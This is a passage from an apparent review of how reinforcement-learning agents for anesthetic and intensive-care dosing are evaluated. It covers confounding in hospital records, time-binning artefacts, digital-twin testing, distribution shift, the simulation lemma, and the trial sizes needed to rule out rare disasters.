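Importance sampling and FQE both assume that the records include everything that affected both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records at some point in their operations, but in 200 of them a vessel has just started to bleed, which the anesthesiologist can see but the record doesn't show. Suppose anesthesiologists give a low dose of propofol to 90% of the bleeding patients and 10% of the others, and that 30% of the bleeding patients and 5% of the others later become unstable, whichever dose they get.

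| Dose | Bleeding patients | Other patients | Later unstable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 80 | 58 | 22% |
| High | 20 | 720 | 42 | 6% |

The dose makes no difference in this example, yet the low dose looks nearly four times as dangerous. Statisticians call this *unmeasured confounding*, and ten times as many records would give the same percentages. An agent trained on these records would choose the high dose for everyone, including bleeding patients, whose blood pressure could fall further as a result in a real operation. The problem doesn't arise when an agent trained in a simulator tries doses at random, because the simulated patient's hidden condition doesn't affect which dose the patient gets.

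Confounding also undermines the popular argument for record-trained agents that patients did better when their clinicians agreed with the agent. Lee and colleagues found that the longer clinicians' ventilation differed from the agent's, the longer patients had low oxygen or an abnormal heart rate or blood pressure. The correlation was 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.22 at the second. But the team measured both disagreement and instability by how long they lasted, and a slow, difficult awakening leaves more time for both. The agent may have disagreed with clinicians mostly in cases that were going badly anyway.

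Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on 47,144 intensive care stays, one to reduce only pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients whose doctors agreed more with the pain-only policy were somewhat more likely to die (a correlation of 0.119), while those whose doctors agreed more with the other policy were less likely to die (−0.316). On their face, these correlations suggest that the pain-only policy is dangerous and the other one is safer.

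The study's analysis allows another explanation for these correlations. The pain-only policy tended to follow the dosing typical of patients with many other illnesses, while the other policy departed further from clinicians' doses the more illnesses a patient had. Agreement with the pain-only policy may therefore be partly a sign of a very sick patient, and agreement with the other policy a sign of a healthier one. Both correlations could then appear even if the choice of doses had no effect on survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and describe their findings as preliminary associations. Their argument that an agent should not be rewarded for pain relief alone is still sensible, but these correlations add little support for it.

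Agreement is even less informative when nobody links it to outcomes. Wanjari reports that a new method raised a sepsis agent's agreement with clinicians in the last steps of treatment from 75.0% to 86.4%, although overall agreement fell from 68.7% to 64.2%. The study interprets late agreement as a good sign in both patients who recovered and patients who died. In the first group, it says, the agent had learned how to get patients discharged, and in the second it had recognized a crisis. Because late agreement counts in the agent's favor whether patients live or die, it can't show that the agent would save anyone. Any improvement on the clinicians' decisions would also count as disagreement, as in the comparison of Schamberg's agent with nine recorded operations.

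### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known example is an agent for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that sepsis causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, which describes an agent that learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of both treatments for each four-hour period. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the agent's policy was better than the clinicians'. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the agent's recommendations.

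That evidence can't support the word "optimal". Sicker patients usually get more vasopressors and are also more likely to die, so an agent with incomplete data on how sick they are can mistake the treatment for the cause of death. A 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues turned the original title into a question and examined what the AI Clinician would have done for individual patients. Frost and Harris cite that critique among work showing that evaluations on records divided into fixed time windows are prone to bias.

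In 2024, Luo, Pan and colleagues argued in a position paper that RL for treatment decisions needs critical re-examination. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records and found that the results changed with the evaluation method and with how they set up the problem. In some cases, random policies scored higher than the RL algorithms. The algorithms may still have learned something, but such scores are poor evidence that they would treat patients well.

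Members of the AI Clinician team have since studied how doctors in a simulated intensive care unit respond to unsafe AI advice. This tests whether doctors can catch an agent's mistakes, but not whether its policy helps patients. Frost's review of 50 studies found prospective trials for three agents trained on patient records, and the AI Clinician is not one of them.

### What fixed time slots do to the records

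Clinicians act at irregular times, perhaps twice in ten minutes when a patient deteriorates and then not for hours. Most RL software is designed for evenly spaced decisions, so developers often average the records within fixed time slots, a practice called binning. Four-hour slots are standard in sepsis research.

Frost and colleagues first looked at what this does to real records. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:24. The recommended binning method pairs the treatment in each time slot with measurements from the slot before. If both events fall in the same slot, the nurse appears to have raised the insulin in response to earlier, perhaps normal readings, and the high reading appears to be the result. In records from 12,238 intensive care patients, binning reversed the order of more than 70% of such pairs, even with one-hour slots. Averaging also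 hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

The team then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts for some preclinical testing. Another RL agent played the clinician. The team used a version that performed at 70% to 80% of its best, to leave room for improvement. This agent chose insulin rates at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and its decisions produced a dataset of 10 million steps.

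The team prepared four versions of this dataset. One kept the original timing, one treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and two averaged the data into slots of two or four hours. The team trained three algorithms on each version: conservative Q-learning, the related implicit Q-learning, and behavioral cloning, a form of imitation learning. It repeated the training 50 times for each combination of algorithm and dataset version, then tested the agents in the simulator on six virtual patients they had not trained on.

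| Timing in the training records | Result in the simulator | FQE estimate for the two RL algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both RL algorithms clearly beat the virtual clinician | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | Only implicit Q-learning improved on the clinician, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour slots | No algorithm improved on the clinician | Much too high |
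| Four-hour slots | All three did worse than the clinician | Much too high |

With four-hour slots, performance was up to 60% lower than with the original timing. FQE on the binned records did not reveal this drop, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. In one place the paper gives this range relative to the virtual clinician's score, but the agents scored no higher than the clinician, so on that reading the overestimate would be at least as large.

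FQE failed because it used the same distorted records the agents had learned from. If binning makes a harmful dose look helpful, the agent learns to give that dose and FQE then rates the choice highly. The same circularity arises when developers test a propofol agent in the simulator they trained it in. Here, the team needed a simulator to expose the fault in the record-based method, because they could carry out the agents' decisions and compare the results with the predictions only there.

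The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Frost and colleagues note that their simulated patients were simpler than real ones, and that decisions in the simulation came at random times, whereas a real clinician acts sooner when a patient looks worse. The good FQE results with the original timing were also obtained under favorable conditions, because the virtual clinician worked from the same kinds of readings that went into the dataset and so could not respond to something unrecorded, like the bleeding vessel.

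The operating-room agents don't have long slots, because their records have one entry per minute or per second. But an anesthesiologist may leave a propofol rate unchanged for 20 minutes, which counts as 20 separate decisions in the propofol agent's training data. That resembles the ten-minute version of Frost's dataset, where FQE was fairly accurate but the agents gained little or nothing. Frost and colleagues suspect that extra decisions give an agent more chances to make a mistake, drift into an unfamiliar state and then make further mistakes.

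### Testing record-trained agents in digital twins

A digital twin is a simulator set up to behave like a particular patient. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 98 of them to test ventilation agents for intensive care. The agents had learned from the records of 11,585 patients. Each agent chose the ventilator settings, the twin calculated their effect on the lungs and blood, and the agent then had to respond to the result.

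The table compares each policy's FQE score with the share of cases in which it met all of the team's safety limits: enough oxygen in the blood, not too much carbon dioxide, and peak airway pressure no higher than 35 cmH₂O. BCQ and DeepVent are existing methods, and T-CQL is the team's own. T-CQL uses the patient's recent history and becomes more cautious when its estimates are uncertain.

| Policy | FQE score | Met all safety limits in the twins |
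|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

All three agents beat the clinicians according to FQE, but only T-CQL beat them in the twins. A developer with only the FQE scores would have ranked DeepVent well above the clinicians, although it met the safety limits less often than they did.

Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the weaknesses of retrospective evaluation. Some of it may instead arise because the two tests measured different things. The FQE reward combined survival with a severity score and driving pressure, a measure of how hard each breath stretches the lungs, while the safety limits concerned blood gases and peak pressure. An agent could do better on the reward and worse on the safety limits without either test being wrong. To separate the two explanations, the team would need to compare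 each policy's FQE score with the same reward measured in the twins.

T-CQL's advantage is also small. The percentages correspond to 47 of the 98 twins for T-CQL and 43 for the clinicians, a difference of four simulated patients. T-CQL's developers ran the comparison. Even the best policy broke at least one limit in more than half of the cases.

Using the twins reintroduces the simulator's weaknesses. The team generated them by drawing values such as lung stiffness and airway resistance from a range calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital, so they are realistic virtual patients rather than copies of 98 individuals. Testing on them would also miss some faults in the training data. The team had grouped its records into two-hour slots, and its results suggest that the agents also made decisions every two hours when tested on the twins. If so, the test could not show how the agents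 would handle irregular timing.

Even so, combining hospital records with a simulator is stronger than using either alone, because confounding in the records and mistakes in a digital twin's gas-exchange equations have different causes. A policy that does well in both is less likely to owe its success to a flaw in one of them. Researchers could use AReS to run a similar test on the propofol agent trained on records. AReS models blood pressure as well as depth of anesthesia, so it would show whether the agent's simulated patients stayed unconscious.

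Lee and colleagues also recommend comprehensive real-time simulations before anyone uses their ventilation agent, even though they have records from more than 14,000 operations. The agent is meant to act every second, but in an operating room the readings reach it late and its commands take time to carry out. The simulations would test whether it remains stable with those delays.

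## Why does performance change in the operating room?

Late readings and slow commands are two of the ways an operating room can differ from the place where an agent was trained. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which an agent is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Shifts can arise in the patients, how they respond, the monitor readings, the situations the agent creates, and how the hospital works.

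### Where the differences come from

The patients may be unlike those the agent practised on, which changes the starting states *s*₀. Their average characteristics may differ, and sick people also vary more than healthy people do. Moore and colleagues quote pharmacological research that found much greater variability in how sick patients' bodies handle drugs. A developer who made the simulated patients older but kept the spread seen in healthy volunteers would still be testing the agent on too narrow a group.

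The response to a dose can also change during an operation, which alters the probability of each next state *s′* given *s* and *a*. A coronary bypass requires a cut of about six inches and division of the breastbone, while a keyhole shoulder repair needs cuts of about a centimeter, so a propofol concentration that is ample for the shoulder repair may be too low for the bypass. Remifentanil has the opposite effect. It lowers the BIS further than propofol alone would, and if the BIS falls too low, the agent can only stop the pump and wait. Blood loss is even harder to handle for an agent trained on PK/PD equations, because bleeding can change both the patient's blood pressure and how the drug spreads through the body.

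Sometimes the patient is responding as expected but the measurement is wrong. The BIS is calculated from a very weak electrical signal at the scalp. Activity in the facial muscles overlaps with the faster brain waves and can raise the BIS in surgical patients, and electrocautery, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, also contaminates the signal. An agent that receives a reading of 65 may then give more propofol to somebody who is already deeply unconscious. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that rapid fluctuations in the BIS predict a patient's reaction to pain, so the fluctuations seem to reflect too little pain relief rather than too little propofol. An agent that responds with more propofol would not treat the lack of pain relief. The monitor's settings can also change the agent's input. In the volunteer study, the BIS monitor could average its readings over 15 or 30 seconds,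 and switching between the two would change the delay before the agent received a change in the BIS.

Some unfamiliar states occur only because the agent is in control. Suppose an agent trained on records has learned to give slightly less propofol than anesthesiologists do. After 20 minutes of slightly low doses, the patient may be lightly anesthetized during a painful step, a combination that hardly appears in the records because clinicians would have prevented it. The agent's value estimates are least reliable in such states. Romero-Hernández and Camara tried to limit this problem in their intensive care agents by training two value networks and using the lower estimate, and by penalizing doses far from the clinicians' own. Those measures make the agent's doses less likely to lead to unfamiliar states, but they can't prevent unfamiliar states caused by surgical events such as bleeding.

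Finally, hospitals change their practices. Suppose a hospital adopts an alarm for falling blood pressure, and its staff begin giving fluids and vasopressors earlier. The agent trained on records from West China Hospital learned mainly from blood pressure. Under the new routine, a normal pressure might mean that the propofol dose is right, or that a vasopressor is masking the effect of an excessive dose. The meaning of one of the agent's main inputs would have changed, even though its software was the same as when it was tested.

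### Prediction tools that hospitals already use

Hospitals have more experience with programs that predict complications than with programs that choose doses. The next two tools are predictive, and they show how much performance on the ward or in the operating room can differ from a published accuracy figure. Because they don't use RL or act on the patient, they can't show what happens in a closed loop.

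The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from electronic records. Its developer had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. In a later Michigan study, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that they suspected infection, and found that the model did no better than chance (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024).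 Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from records that already reflected clinicians' suspicions.

The second tool, the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) made by Edwards Lifesciences, is used in the operating room. It analyzes the shape of the arterial pressure wave and scores the risk of hypotension from 0 to 100, where hypotension is defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Its reported AUC in the original validation was 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead.

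Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that the choice of data had made the task too easy. The developers took examples of patients about to become hypotensive from readings 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at the time. They took examples of patients who stayed well from the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch with pressure always above 75 mmHg. Any reading under 75 in this dataset was therefore followed by hypotension. A program could learn that rule from the current pressure alone and never raise a false alarm in the test, but a patient in a real operation can stay at 72 mmHg for some time and then recover. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers also left out episodes caused by interventions such as clamping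 a vessel or repositioning the patient, which are part of ordinary surgery.

The developers answered part of this criticism by arguing that leaving out patients who ended up between 65 and 75 mmHg was not a serious limitation, since an alarm for someone in that range might be useful anyway. Critics replied that such alarms could lead to overtreatment. One of the eight later validations that Enevoldsen and Vistisen examined did favor HPI. It compared the index directly with current pressure and found AUCs of 0.926 for HPI and 0.807 for pressure. But its methods section didn't explain the data selection well enough to show why only the HPI curve had the suspicious shape.

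Newer comparisons mostly support the critics. *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse et al., 2024) reports AUCs of 0.89 for HPI and 0.88 for current blood pressure in 100 surgical patients. On this evidence, HPI predicts hypotension reasonably well, but a blood pressure alarm set at 72 or 73 mmHg predicts it almost as well.

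*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual alarms in 91 patients, who had 448 hypotensive episodes.

| Alarm | Share followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|
| HPI of 85 or more, at once | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| HPI of 85 or more for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg, at once | 27.3% | 0.8% |
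| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% |

Most of HPI's advantage over a simple pressure alarm came from waiting 40 seconds to see whether the problem persisted. Rellum and colleagues still see a case for the index because the same HPI value could occur at quite different pressures, which may mean that the shape of the wave adds information, and because nobody has tried the delayed pressure alarm in patients.

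HPI's accuracy also seems to depend on the operation. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a study in which HPI had only moderate to low accuracy in 20 people receiving part of a living donor's liver. The study is too small to show how much worse HPI performs in this operation, but blood volume and vessel tone change quickly during a liver transplant, which may explain the lower accuracy.

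Better blood pressure hasn't clearly led to better outcomes either. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, found that HPI-guided care shortened the time below 65 mmHg by an average of 16 minutes, though results varied widely between trials. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomized 917 patients at 28 hospitals and found moderate or severe kidney injury in 6.1% with HPI and 7.0% without. Given the uncertainty, the risk with HPI could be anywhere from roughly half to one and a half times the risk without it. The team didn't record blood pressures during surgery or check whether staff followed the protocol, so it is unclear whether HPI failed to raise the pressure or a higher pressure failed to protect the kidneys. A smaller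 trial in lung surgery, described in *Year in Review 2025*, found less hypotension with HPI but no reduction in kidney injury.

The same mistakes are easy to make with an RL agent. The West China team had sensible reasons for leaving out operations with large gaps in the data, but if gaps are more common when a case goes badly, the test set had a smaller share of such cases than the agent would meet in the operating room.

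Recent RL studies often use an even narrower test. Romero-Hernández and Camara held back 20% of their intensive care stays for testing, and Frost and Harris set aside 10% of the patients in their insulin dataset. Both studies used MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, so the test patients were new to the agents but the monitors, staff habits and local protocols were the same. Lee and colleagues' 2023 ventilation study used a second hospital, where the gap between the agent's lower bound and the clinicians' upper bound shrank from 0.59 to 0.35. The agent still scored higher than the clinicians there, but only in off-policy estimates.

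### How far a small error can go

An agent makes hundreds of decisions in one operation, so a small error in the simulator can have a large effect on its total score. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in RL, puts a limit on this effect. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|*V*ₛᵢₘ(*s*) − *V*(*s*)| ≤ *e*ᵣ/(1 − γ) + γ*e*ₚ/(2(1 − γ)²)

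*V*ₛᵢₘ(*s*) and *V*(*s*) are the values of the same policy, starting from state *s*, in the simulator and in reality, and γ is the discount factor. *e*ᵣ is the largest error in the simulator's reward for any state and action. The simulator's prediction error for a given state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state, and *e*ₚ is the largest such error for any state and action. If a stable patient always stays stable in the simulator but has a 0.5% chance of collapse in reality, the probabilities of staying stable and of collapsing are each off by 0.005, so the prediction error is 0.01.

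The proof compares one step with the next. Let *D* be the largest difference between *V*ₛᵢₘ and *V* in any state.

1. A policy's value is its reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The reward now is off by at most *e*ᵣ.
2. Even with the right probabilities, the simulator's value for each next state could be off by up to *D*. After discounting, this adds at most γ*D*.
3. The probabilities may be wrong too. *e*ₚ counts every misplaced bit of probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so the misplaced amount is *e*ₚ/2. Values lie between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This error therefore adds at most γ*e*ₚ/(2(1 − γ)).
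4. Together, *D* ≤ *e*ᵣ + γ*e*ₚ/(2(1 − γ)) + γ*D*.
5. Subtracting γ*D* from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the simulator's rewards are exact (*e*ᵣ = 0) and *e*ₚ = 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. That is nearly half the highest possible value, for a simulator whose probabilities are wrong by half a percentage point.

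This limit is a worst case, not a prediction. It slightly overstates the largest possible gap between the simulated and real values, because the proof counts the same misplaced probability again at every step. Lobel and Parr track that probability more carefully, get a limit of 33.1 for the same numbers, and construct a case that reaches it. In clinical terms, the simulated patient stays stable and earns one point at every step, while the real patient has a 0.5% chance at each step of entering an inescapable state that earns nothing. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 66.9.

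This is far too pessimistic for most errors in an anesthetic simulator. If the BIS drifts five points high, the agent can correct it and lose little reward. Cardiac arrest is much closer to Lobel and Parr's example. The average size of a simulator's errors is therefore less informative than whether the patient can recover from their consequences.

The lemma's limit also depends heavily on γ. At 0.69, the value in Moore's propofol agent, the same *e*ₚ gives a limit of only about 1% of the scale (with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The limit is this small because the score gives almost no weight to anything more than a minute away, not because the simulator is any better. Such a score is a poor way to judge a four-hour operation.

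Nobody can use the lemma to certify an agent for surgery, because *e*ₚ is the largest error over all states, including those nobody has observed. This measure can also be far too strict. If a deterministic simulator predicts a BIS of 50.0 and the real reading is always 50.1, the two next states count as completely different and *e*ₚ takes its maximum of 2, although the difference is clinically insignificant.

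*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy produces in the simulator, instead of the maximum. This is closer to what a developer could check, because it excludes errors in states the policy never enters. But training determines which states the policy enters, and if the simulator wrongly rewards very low doses, the agent will learn to give them. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the lemma's limit.

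### What the remedies assume

Fitting the simulator to data from real patients can make it more realistic only if the data contain the behavior that matters. In Moore's example, identical-looking patients responded very differently because of *k*ₑ₀, the constant that sets how quickly propofol reaches the brain. Once the blood concentration has been steady for long enough, the effect-site concentration equals it, whatever *k*ₑ₀ is. Hours of smooth maintenance therefore contain almost no information about *k*ₑ₀, and the modeler has to estimate it from induction and changes of dose. Fitting also can't recover events too rare to appear in the data.

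Domain randomization selects the policy with the highest average value across the simulator settings the agent might draw, while robust training selects the policy with the highest value in its worst setting. Suppose policy A scores 95 in ordinary patients and 20 in the 1% who are unusually sensitive to propofol, while policy B scores 90 and 70. Randomization in those proportions selects A, which averages 94.25 against 89.8 for B. Robust training selects B, even though it scores five points lower in ordinary patients. The choice of settings also becomes critical in robust training, because one unrealistic simulated patient can make the policy too cautious for real patients.

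Both methods assume that reality is somewhere among the settings, and changing the numbers in an equation doesn't add a missing term. Suppose a simulator calculates blood pressure as

pressure = baseline − *b* × *C*

where *C* is the propofol concentration and *b* is the patient's sensitivity. The developer draws a million patients with different baselines and sensitivities. If *C* is steady, the pressure is steady in every one of them. Whenever the pressure falls, propofol is the cause, and giving less is always the cure.

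Wijeysundera and colleagues (2022), in an editorial on the HPI dispute, list blood loss, surgical manipulation and the widening of blood vessels under anesthesia as causes of low pressure. This simulator models only the effect of the drug. If a real patient with a *b* of 4 and a concentration of 3 bleeds enough to lose 2 mmHg a minute, the pressure falls by 20 mmHg in ten minutes. The agent reduces the propofol, as it learned to do, but even stopping it completely can raise the pressure by only 4 × 3 = 12 mmHg, and the patient may wake up. The patient needs fluid and a surgeon to find the bleeding vessel, and the agent can provide neither. Training on more simulated patients would not help, because the simulator does not include bleeding.

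Developers can add unexplained disturbances to the simulator, as Moore and colleagues did when they tested their agent. This helps somewhat, because the agent encounters changes that its own doses didn't cause. But a disturbance that passes by itself differs from bleeding, which continues until somebody treats it. The SimRetract policy without an instrument mask had a similar problem, because moving the retractor around an almost empty simulated scene could not prepare it for drapes and people.

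The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar states and hand control back to the clinician. A program can measure how far the current readings are from the training data, or compare several trained value networks and stop when they disagree. Neither method requires a simulator that contains every mechanism, but both can miss an unfamiliar state if its readings resemble the training data. They would probably have missed the volunteer who fell asleep, because the readings were below target and steady, a situation the agent's random starting points had covered many times. A detector that also tracked how long the pump had been off would have had a better chance of catching it.

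It also assumes that a clinician can take over in time. In Rellum's figures, waiting 40 seconds nearly doubled the share of pressure alarms that were correct, but an agent would still be dosing during that time. Even the better HPI alarm came only about 2.6 minutes before hypotension on average, roughly how long propofol takes to reach its peak effect. A clinician who takes over from an agent that has just given too much may see the patient get worse before any correction shows.

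## How much testing would show that rare disasters are rare?

Suppose that once in every 10,000 operations, an agent gives a propofol overdose that the clinician can't correct in time. A developer who tests the agent on 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of seeing no such overdose. From those 1,000 cases, the developer could still easily calculate an upper limit on the risk.

### What an uneventful run rules out

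If the risk in each case is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* cases without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the risk at which an uneventful run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Taking logarithms of both sides leads to a simpler version, because *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

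*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

The propofol study's 15 uneventful cases give an exact upper limit of 18% on the rate of serious harm, so the study is compatible with an agent that seriously harms more than one person in six. For the gallbladder robot that Kim and colleagues tested, eight successes in eight operations are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% on the unfavorable side, and a two-sided 95% interval would reach down to 63%. Counting the robot's 17 tasks separately does not improve on the 69% limit. The 136 successful tasks give a failure rate of at most 2.2% per task, but a robot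 that failed at that rate would complete all 17 tasks in only 69% of operations.

Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 cases without a disaster. The limit applies only to patients like those tested, so operations on healthy adults would leave the risk in frail patients unknown. It also assumes that someone would have noticed any disaster. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

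The 18% figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and it is far above the risk an anesthesiologist would expect from an hour of closely watched sedation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a count of zero with what they already know about the risk, instead of reporting a deliberately cautious limit. This works well for a familiar drug, but most of the earlier evidence about a newly learned policy is simulated. Suppose a developer treats the simulator's results as equivalent to 3,000 earlier cases with one disaster. Fifteen volunteers without a disaster would then move the estimated risk from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3,015, so the estimate would still depend almost entirely on the simulator.

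### How rare the disasters are now

The Royal College of Anaesthetists' national audits give some of the best figures for rare events. In *Peri-operative cardiac arrest*, Armstrong, Soar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 881 cardiac arrests that UK hospitals reported over 12 months in 2021 and 2022. The Association of Anaesthetists' *National analysis shows that 1 in 3000 patients experience cardiac arrest* puts the annual caseload at 2.71 million anesthetics, which makes the rate about 1 in 3,000. The count covers the whole period around surgery. In *NAP7 headlines and summary of key findings*, Soar, Kane and Armstrong report that 26% of the arrests happened before surgery started and 17% after the patient had left the recovery area.

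The risk of arrest also varies between patients, from about 1 in 8,000 in people without significant other illness to 1 in 1,200 in frail people over 65 and 1 in 170 in patients with a predicted risk of early death above 10%. The reviewers judged that drug choice or dosing had contributed to a substantial proportion of the arrests, and these cases are directly relevant to dosing agents. In several cases, clinicians had given too much of a drug or given it too fast at induction, sometimes with propofol and remifentanil.

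The measured rate of severe allergic reactions depends on how researchers look for them. *Peri-Operative Anaphylaxis* gives about 1 in 10,000 from recent UK and French data, but cites a two-week study of 12 UK hospitals that confirmed 1 in 2,297. *Incidence of perioperative hypersensitivity reactions* (Gonzalez-Estrada, Avila-Castano and colleagues, 2022) quotes 1 in 6,537 from US administrative records. An agent giving propofol would seldom cause such a reaction. In the UK audit that *Allergic and other adverse reactions to drugs used in anesthesia and surgery* describes, antibiotics caused 94 reactions and muscle relaxants 65, while propofol and five other drugs together caused 13. But whichever drug caused the reaction, the agent would still be controlling the propofol pump while the patient's blood pressure collapsed.

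The *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) found about one report of awareness per 19,600 anesthetics. The rate was 1 in 8,200 when patients received a muscle relaxant, which prevents them from moving to show that they are awake, and 1 in 135,900 when they didn't. Patients made these reports unprompted. Pavilion Health Today's *Largest ever study of awareness during general anaesthesia published* notes that estimates reach 1 in 600 when patients are asked directly. A trial that waited for complaints could therefore miss most cases.

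| Event | Rate | Uneventful cases for a 95% limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, frail patients over 65 | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Cardiac arrest, all patients | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Cardiac arrest, no significant other illness | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Awareness, unprompted reports | 1 in 19,600 | 59,000 |

The last column understates how many operations are needed, because it assumes that no events occur. An agent exactly as safe as current practice would average three cardiac arrests in 9,000 operations. It would have only a 5% chance of having none and passing the test. With three arrests, the upper limit on the arrest rate rises to about 7.75/*n*, or 1 in 1,160, so the test could not rule out that the agent more than doubles the risk.

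### Comparing two groups of patients

Because operations carry a risk of disaster whoever sets the dose, the fairest test compares patients randomly assigned to the agent with others assigned to usual care. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

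Take an event that affects 0.13% of patients. Moore and colleagues quoted this rate for awareness, and *Frequency of intraoperative cardiac arrest and medium-term survival* found the same rate for cardiac arrest at one hospital, with 52 in 40,379 anesthetics in 2007. If an agent halved the risk to 0.065%, then

*n* = 7.85 × 0.001948 / 0.0000004225 ≈ 36,200

The comparison would need about 36,200 patients in each group and would depend on roughly 47 events in one group and 24 in the other. The 28-hospital trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index enrolled 917 patients.

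The trial size needed rises almost in proportion to an event's rarity. Detecting a halving of the UK's rate of cardiac arrest takes about 141,000 patients per group. Detecting the same reduction in unprompted reports of awareness takes 923,000 per group, and the two groups together would equal two thirds of the UK's annual caseload. Harm is easier to detect than benefit if it is large enough. A trial could detect a doubling of the 0.13% risk with 18,100 patients per group, but it would expose 18,100 people to an agent that might be twice as dangerous.

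### Why an average score hides them

Simulation can test many more patients than trials can, but the usual score is an average, which rare disasters hardly affect. Suppose Moore's agent let one patient in 10,000 lie awake for five minutes with a BIS of 90 and a target of 50. With a penalty of 40 points every five seconds, that patient would add 60 × 40 = 2,400 points to the agent's total penalty, or 0.24 points per patient when averaged over all 10,000. In four-hour operations, the agent could offset this by keeping everyone else's BIS closer to the target by less than 0.0001 of a point.

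A *tail measure* looks at the worst cases separately. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance, is the average loss among a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If *L* is the loss in one operation, the 1% version is

CVaR = min over *c* of { *c* + E[max(*L* − *c*, 0)] / 0.01 }

The best *c* is the loss that separates the worst 1% of operations from the rest. Suppose policy A has a loss of 1,000 in one operation out of every 1,000 and a loss of 10 in the others, while policy B always has a loss of 12. A has the lower average loss, at 10.99 against 12. But in the worst 1% of A's operations, a tenth have a loss of 1,000 and the rest have a loss of 10, so A's CVaR is 109, while B's is 12.

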